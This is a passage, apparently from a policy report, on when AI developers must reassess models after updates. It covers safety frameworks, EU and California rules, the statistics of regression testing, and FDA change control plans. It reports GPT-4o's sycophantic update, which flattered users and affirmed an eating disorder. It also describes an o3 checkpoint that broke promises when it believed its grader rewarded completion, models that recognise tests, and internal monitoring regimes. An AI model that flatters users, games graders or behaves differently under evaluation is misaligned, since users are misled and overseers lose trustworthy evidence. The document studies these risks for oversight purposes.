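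OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI can identify these updates only by measuring the gains.

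Developers can find it hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. The company has since revised this threshold's definition twice. Under the July version, AI tools that merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed don't cross the threshold.

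### A trigger that fired before release

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes how the company reached this conclusion after several days of internal evaluations, along with expert assessments. A model at the Critical threshold could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

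For this case, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt in which the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training and evaluations continued under stricter isolation. A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face also prompted the new measures. Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether the new security rules count as the missing safeguards, which the wording doesn't settle.

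OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 22 September, describing it as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

The episode also moved reassessment earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. Even so, the proposal is a large change from a policy organised mainly around release. It would apply during the kind of training that made o3 side more with its grader.

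### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. This exemption is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

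These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Most systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be subject to them only if their designs later change significantly, which gives makers some reason to avoid such changes to old systems.

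The duties for general-purpose models do apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that its provider trains further still counts as the same model, and the provider must keep the same documentation up to date. Another firm that modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, but its duties cover only what it changed.

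Providers of the most powerful models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code comes closest of these rules to change impact analysis. A signatory must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined the reasoning. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

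OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exception is reasonable when the new model replaces the old one, but customers may keep using the old one for many months.

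The governance framework also sets a lower threshold for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A change could therefore matter under one framework but not the other.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to resemble California's law, was due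 to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Four changes compared with the triggers

The table sets out what can prompt a new assessment or report.

| Rule | Compute | Time | Capability or risk | Release or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | – | Every three to six months | Significantly more capable than models already analysed | System card with each release |
| OpenAI's two frameworks | – | Check every six months | Plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | New frontier model, or significant change in deployment |
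| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | – | – | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | First external release |
| EU Code of Practice | – | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Reasons for accepting the risk materially undermined | Material change in tools, use or integration |
| EU guidelines, for firms modifying another's model | More than a third of the original | – | – | – |
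| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | – | – | Unplanned change that affects compliance | Unplanned change of purpose |
| California's SB 53 | – | Summaries on internal use, about every three months | – | New or substantially modified frontier model |

Suppose the maker of Letters fine-tunes a published model on the 500 morphine letters, each 1,000 tokens long. Three passes through them make 1.5 million tokens. The computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original developer used 15 trillion, the EU guidelines' threshold of a third of the original training computation would correspond to about 5 trillion. The fine-tune is more than three million times too small to count. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that left it broadly misaligned would also have fallen far short.

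If a developer fine-tunes its own model, the compute rule doesn't apply, and the need for reassessment depends on whether the change is material. Capability triggers are a poor guide to this because training that weakens refusals can leave a model exactly as capable as before, so it need not trigger Anthropic's rule for separate analyses. Such training could undermine the reasoning that the Code requires, but the developer would have grounds to believe so only if it had retested the refusals.

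*A new system prompt* is the easiest change to miss. None of the rules mentions system prompts as a trigger for reassessment, and editing a prompt doesn't obviously make a model "substantially modified" under California's law. The Code's general test could cover an edit that materially changed the model's behaviour, if the developer noticed the change. The harmful edits to Claude Code's and Grok's prompts lasted only days or hours, so a six-monthly check wouldn't have helped in either case.

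The Code explicitly covers connecting a model to a new tool, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers it if the tool is a significant new feature. California's wording is less helpful because it refers to a modified model, and connecting a tool doesn't change the model's weights. Under Anthropic's policy, it is unclear whether a model counts as more capable when the gain comes from the software around it. The answer could matter a great deal, because scaffolding had a large effect on the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

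Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an unreleased model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Staff might have used the model for some time before that determination. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically goes into the next Risk Report. California requires its summaries for internal use, but the EU Code requires a model report only when the model goes on the market.

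OpenAI treats internal use more strictly than it did in 2025. Since August 2026, it has required automated monitoring of training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It extended this requirement to all use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring can supply evidence during the weeks before anyone writes a report, though it isn't a reassessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

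Small fine-tunes and prompt edits can therefore escape every trigger, particularly if they make a model less safe without making it more capable.

### What happens with minor releases

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from the same week, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each "frontier model release". Which releases the promise covers therefore depends on what OpenAI decides to call a frontier model.

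Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its policy at the time required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and Anthropic judged that the model had reached neither threshold. It voluntarily ran a set of safety tests and reported the results. This is a good way to handle a minor release, because a reader can see why the assessment was lighter and what Anthropic tested.

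One card can also cover several products. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 together because they are configurations of the same model, with the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos without them. A claim that the product will refuse to help with a cyberattack might therefore be true of Fable but false of Mythos, so the card has to specify which product such a claim applies to.

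The system card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, which makes it more like a configuration record. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Without that entry, someone comparing Astra with a later model might mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do damage than one that answers a question and stops, so the new product deserved its own entry even though the model was the same.

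### Who checks the developer's judgement

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

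Under the policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its main procedures, but not of whether the conclusions were right. In this respect the check is a little like the audits of carmakers' update procedures under UN Regulation 156.

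At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

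An evaluator who sees only finished models has to rely on the developer to report what has changed. With an employee's access, the evaluator could find an update that nobody thought worth reporting, much as NRC inspectors examine a sample of the changes that a nuclear plant's operator approved itself. At OpenAI, whether evaluators find such updates will depend partly on the agreed scope of their work, because a group engaged to study sabotage in one model might never look at an ordinary prompt edit.

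### Why the triggers are light, and what critics say

Developers argue that assessing a model too often makes the assessments worse. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It made a similar argument for separating Risk Reports from releases, saying that a report that must stay useful for months can be more thorough than one prepared for a launch.

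OpenAI can now release better models more often, because improvements in reasoning need less training than earlier advances did. To keep up, it uses automated tests, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. This is sensible, but the governance framework commits OpenAI to little in between. It says that the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model.

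Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore no longer promises to meet its strictest recommendations whatever its competitors do. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let Anthropic deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or had the required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

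Critics object most to the loss of fixed commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that the earlier policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects instead that OpenAI's 2025 text does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. Without those details, an outsider can't tell how close a model came to a threshold.

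The developers are probably right that a rigid calendar produces rushed tests, and a twofold increase in compute was never a precise measure of danger. But the critics have identified a real weakness, which is that a developer can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and changed the rule on separate analyses in the process. Its board must approve each new version, and the company publishes a list of the changes. A nuclear operator, however, can't rewrite 10 CFR 50.59.

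Flexible triggers would be easier to trust if developers recorded how they applied them, as nuclear operators must when they approve their own changes. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record its reasons each time it decides not to reassess a model after an update. For a prompt edit, an engineer might write such a record in a few minutes. METR could then pick twenty of these updates at random and run the tests that the developer skipped.

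## Retesting after a change: how much is needed and what it shows

Suppose METR picks an update that a developer decided not to reassess, and runs one of the skipped tests on both versions. The old version gives 5 bad answers in 500 and the new one gives 8. The difference could easily be luck, but the true failure rate could also have almost tripled, and 500 trials are too few to tell. A regression test repeats an earlier test to see whether something has got worse. What it can show depends on which tests the developer repeats, how much worsening it will accept and how many trials it runs.

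### Which tests to repeat

The initial list of tests to rerun comes from the safety case and consists of the tests that support each claim the change could affect. After a change to the weights, such as the training on morphine letters, that list will be incomplete, so the maker of Letters should also test a broad sample of requests unrelated to medicine.

The broad sample is the easiest part to cut when time is short, but a broader set of evaluations exposed the harm done by the length limits in Claude Code's prompt. The maker should also test the assembled system, with the prompt, numerical precision and tools that clinics will use.

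The log has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They found that logs which record only "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If Letters refused fewer harmless requests, its total failures could fall from 40 to 30 even though unsafe doses rose from 2 to 6.

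### How much worsening to accept

Developers often report that a test found "no significant difference" between two versions. This is weak reassurance, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference even when there is one. Drug trials have a better method, the non-inferiority test. The tester first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest worsening they would accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out anything larger. With observed failure rates $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ from $n$ trials each, it passes if

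$$\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{\text{old}}(1-\hat p_{\text{old}})+\hat p_{\text{new}}(1-\hat p_{\text{new}})}{n}}<\delta.$$

The square root measures the uncertainty due to luck, and the factor 1.645 means that a version worse by the full margin has about a 5% chance of passing. If the old version fails 5 times in 500 and the new version 8 times, the left side is 1.8 percentage points. The new version would not pass if the margin were half a point, although an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between the two.

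The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would do. If Letters drafts 200,000 letters a year, a margin of half a percentage point allows 1,000 more bad drafts. A clinic might accept that many more clumsy greetings, but not that many more wrong doses. Wrong doses need a fixed limit that no version may exceed, however bad its predecessor was.

An update may improve software on one measure of quality and worsen it on another. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, would accept a version that is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. With a margin of five points, a version that scored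 83% and 92% would be acceptable. A regulator who considered a missed stroke much worse than a false alarm could set a narrower margin for detection.

### How many trials

To test a fixed ceiling, the simplest approach is to run $n$ trials and require no failures. If a version fails each independent trial with probability $p$, its chance of passing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

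$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The maker of Letters would therefore need about 30,000 trials without an unsafe dose to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and another 30,000 for the next release. If it allowed one failure, it would need about 47,400 trials. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a research institute, that a self-driving car would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it is about as safe as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

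A version that passes a retest without a failure can still fail many times in use. If it fails on average once in 10,000 letters, there is a 95% chance of at least one unsafe dose in the next 30,000. Customers may care more about getting through the coming year without a failure than about the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of doing so.

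To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ by comparing two versions, the number of trials for each version is

$$n=(1.645+0.842)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise, called its power.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 540 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
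| 1% | 1.5% | 6,100 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 128,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 62,000 |

A program can grade 6,100 short answers from each version overnight. A pharmacist reading both sets at one answer a minute would need about 200 hours, and the comparison would still miss a real rise to 1.5% one time in five.

These formulas assume independent trials, which test prompts rarely are. Suppose the maker produces its 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals 100 times each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of trials by $1+99\times0.2=20.8$, leaving the equivalent of about 1,440 independent trials. A clean result would then support a failure rate of roughly 1 in 480, about twenty times higher than if the prompts were independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability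 Assessments*, describe how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see how far those doubts reduce their confidence.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the maker repeats 20 independent suites, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Staff who get used to false alarms may start to ignore real failures. A sensible rule is to rerun any failed suite with new prompts, and to decide in advance how many trials the rerun will have and what result will block the release.

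### Small losses that add up

Suppose each monthly update makes failures 5% more frequent than before, so that the first raises the rate from 1% to 1.05%. After two years the rate is

$$1\%\times1.05^{24}=3.2\%.$$

Comparing each version with its predecessor is very unlikely to reveal this decline. With 6,100 trials per version, the first update would trigger an alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an update that changed nothing. Detecting that first change with 80% power would take about 500,000 trials per version, but about 510 trials of each would be enough to detect the larger difference between the original and the twenty-fourth update. If the maker compared every update with the original using 6,100 trials, it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the decline by the ninth update.

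Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline "bio-creep", and it can happen even if every update improves something. Suppose ContaCT's maker replaces the version that scores 87% and 89% with the one that scores 83% and 92%, and later replaces that with one that scores 86% and 88%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the last version is worse than the original on both measures. Comparing the last version with the original would reveal the decline.

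Feng and colleagues simulated a similar series in which each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating between versions. When each version only had to pass a comparison with the latest approved one, both measures fell well below their starting values.

Comparing new versions only with the original doesn't work well either. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. A regulator who used only the original as the standard did about as badly as one who approved everything, because a much-improved version could lose most of its gains and still match the original.

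As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because a 5% risk of error on each update adds up. In their simulations, this controlled the decline and still let most good updates through. However, the more lenient comparison with the latest version gave better average performance when the proposed versions alternately improved and worsened. A developer that can't run so many comparisons could keep the original and the best version so far, and test each update against both.

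*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees assume patients and data stay much the same. But clinics change the drugs they prescribe and the questions they ask. The maker of Letters should therefore run the old and new versions on the same recent requests, instead of comparing new results with scores saved two years ago. This requires keeping the old version in working order, including its code and prompt. A customer of a hosted model can lose its baseline when the provider withdraws the snapshot.

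### When the old version's record still counts

If an earlier release of Letters has drafted a million letters without an unsafe dose, restarting testing from zero after every change seems wasteful. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this rule too strict because a small change can badly damage reliability but rarely does. That may be a fair judgement about conventional software, but it is riskier to assume the same of trained models, because a short fine-tuning run can do a lot of harm.

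Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and updates those probabilities as results come in. Few people can justify starting probabilities in such detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the new version is no worse", and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those statements.

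The old version's record is most useful if the new version is probably no worse, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this unconditional improvement. Suppose the maker of Letters leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate checker that can only block drafts. Any unsafe letter that gets past the new system would also have got past the old one, so the change should not make the system less safe. Some doubt remains, because the checker could contain a bug that corrupts drafts, or clinicians might read less carefully once they know drafts are being checked.

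Let $\varphi$ be the assessor's confidence in the improvement, $p_r$ the failure rate that the new version has to beat, and $\varepsilon$ a stricter target that the developers aimed for. After a very long failure-free record for the old version and $n$ failure-free trials of the new one, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets $p_r$ is at least

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_r)^{n}}.$$

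The table applies this to a required rate of 1 in 10,000 and a target of 1 in 100,000.

| Confidence that the change made nothing worse | New trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% confidence in the change, the maker needs little more than a quarter of the 30,000 trials. These are best-case figures because they assume an unlimited record for the old version. They also assume that neither version has failed, that trials are independent, that each version's failure rate stays constant, and that the assessor already had some confidence that both versions would meet the stricter target.

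The last row should make readers suspicious. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, an assessor who is confident enough in the change could skip all new trials. The safety claim would then depend entirely on $\varphi$, which should be based on how often similar changes, checked in the same way, have done harm. By the same arithmetic as before, the maker would need 59 past changes, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty is harmful.

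Fine-tuning doesn't meet the condition because it can make a model fail on requests it used to handle correctly, as quantization does when it flips individual answers. At most, the maker might believe that its updates are *usually* no worse than the previous version.

Salako and colleagues explain that, under this weaker belief, a growing failure-free record for the old version eventually reduces confidence in the new one. An assessor who is 95% confident in the improvement overall might be wrong in the very cases where the old version was exceptionally good. The longer the old version runs without failing, the more likely it is to be one of those cases. In one of their calculations, for a required failure rate of 1 in 100 million, confidence in the new version peaks after about 460 million failure-free runs of the old version and then declines.

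Even certainty that the new version is more reliable doesn't justify treating it as the old one with a few more tests. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that an assessor who starts from their beliefs about the old system's failure rate will be too optimistic about the new one. Suppose the old system might fail once in 100 uses, and the new one once in 1,000. The old system would almost never survive 1,000 tests, but the new one would survive them 37% of the time. The improvement can therefore make failures rare enough that testing often misses them.

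A developer can use this method for added filters and other changes outside the model, but it should normally collect new evidence after changing the weights. It can gather some of that evidence while the changed model is in use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose releasing a new system on a small scale and expanding as safe operation accumulates, so that early mistakes affect few people. This works only if the developer can recognise the mistakes.

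### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The update made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

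The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

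Before release, OpenAI's checks gave these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one |

OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results from tests and users. It released the update, a decision it later called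 "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would not have helped much, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its user trials relied partly on the same ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, a trial that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it could have measured approval as precisely as it liked and still had this problem. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but OpenAI should have given them more weight because they were more independent of the training.

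OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts, have users do more testing before release, and give users more control over the model's personality. In the second account, it went further and said it would now block a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the evidence for them was only qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

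OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These reforms are sensible, but a new test for sycophancy won't catch other problems. The rule that experts' doubts can block a release is more useful against the next unexpected problem, provided that managers apply it even when test results are good.

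### Worn-out tests and models that recognise them

A test set becomes less reliable when its questions get into the training data, or when developers use it so often that they select versions for doing well on those particular questions. The second can happen without cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and compares them on 1,000 questions. If luck affects each candidate independently, the best will score about 82.4% on average, but its expected score on new questions is still 80%.

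Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate only on data collected after its developer proposed it. The maker of Letters could similarly withhold some recent requests from its engineers, use them for one release decision and then replace them. Whenever it replaces the test requests, it has to run the baseline on the new ones too, or it won't know whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

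Fresh questions don't help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This is worth taking seriously because a late o3 checkpoint tested by Højmark and colleagues broke its promise far more often when it believed that its grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers had trained the model to hold that belief, so the result doesn't show how often models recognise ordinary tests.

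If a new release of Letters recognises 90% of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those, only 3,000 of 30,000 trials without a failure provide evidence about ordinary use. The result then supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the release recognised every prompt, no number of trials would be enough. Nobody knows the true share of prompts it recognises, so the maker can't simply correct for it.

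The maker can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by building tests from real requests, with permission and without patients' names, and running them in the same software that clinics use. It can also have pharmacists check a random sample of the drafts that clinics receive. If 3 of 3,000 test drafts contain a wrong dose but 30 of 3,000 live drafts on similar cases do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The maker should then stop relying on the test until it knows why the error rates differ.

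## Approving changes in advance: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

The maker of Letters sets its own limits on how much worse an update may be, so it could loosen them when a release it badly wanted fell short. The maker of a medical device can set out its planned changes, tests and pass marks in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and ask the FDA to authorise the plan before the work begins. Once the FDA has done so, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without asking again.

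### When a device change needs a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is stricter. Dubin and colleagues counted thousands of supplements to these approvals. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate and don't need the strictest controls.

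The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how these plans fit the ordinary rule for changes. The maker of a 510(k) device needs a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change to its intended use. The rule for high-risk devices is broader, requiring a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker is the first to judge whether a change needs review, as a nuclear operator is under 10 CFR 50.59. It documents smaller changes in its quality system, which is its set of procedures for designing, making and checking products.

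An improvement can count as a significant effect, so a company that retrains an image classifier every quarter might need four submissions a year if each version is clearly more accurate. It may prefer to save the improvements for one large release, which leaves patients with the weaker version for longer and makes it harder to tell which change caused a new problem.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer doesn't need to submit a supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

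Predetermined change control plans were in use before the law provided for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, dates the first plans to as early as 2020. In February of that year, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, and its maker used such a plan to cover future modifications. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The 2023 draft covered only machine learning, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*, while the final version covers AI in general.

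### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital might receive a model adapted to its own patients, so two hospitals could run different weights under one product name.

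The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker must keep test data away from the people and software that train the model, and most of the test data should come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The maker compares each new version with the original as well as the latest version, to guard against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. It also retests any feature that the change might have affected by accident.

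In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effects of the changes on one another, and their combined effect. This quickly gets harder as changes are added. If a plan lists $n$ changes that the maker can adopt or skip independently, the device could have any of $2^n$ configurations, which is 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes so that it can review the plan efficiently. Having fewer configurations to assess is another good reason to keep the list short.

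A change belongs in a plan only if the maker can test it and it keeps the device within its intended use. The FDA considers three kinds generally suitable: retraining that improves measured performance, new sources of the same type of input, and some changes in use, such as use for a particular group of patients within the population already covered. It may also accept limited new inputs, such as a patient's age. The table shows which changes a plan could and could not cover in the FDA's hypothetical examples.

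| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection within a set margin of the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | More phones and tablets whose cameras meet set specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
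| Ventilator advice | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube detector for chest X-rays | Better detection, and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the last example, the collapsed-lung feature is as accurate as the feeding-tube detector, and the maker trained it on the same image database. It still needs a submission because the authorised plan did not cover collapsed lungs, and the FDA has not considered how a wrong answer would affect those patients.

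### A new X-ray machine

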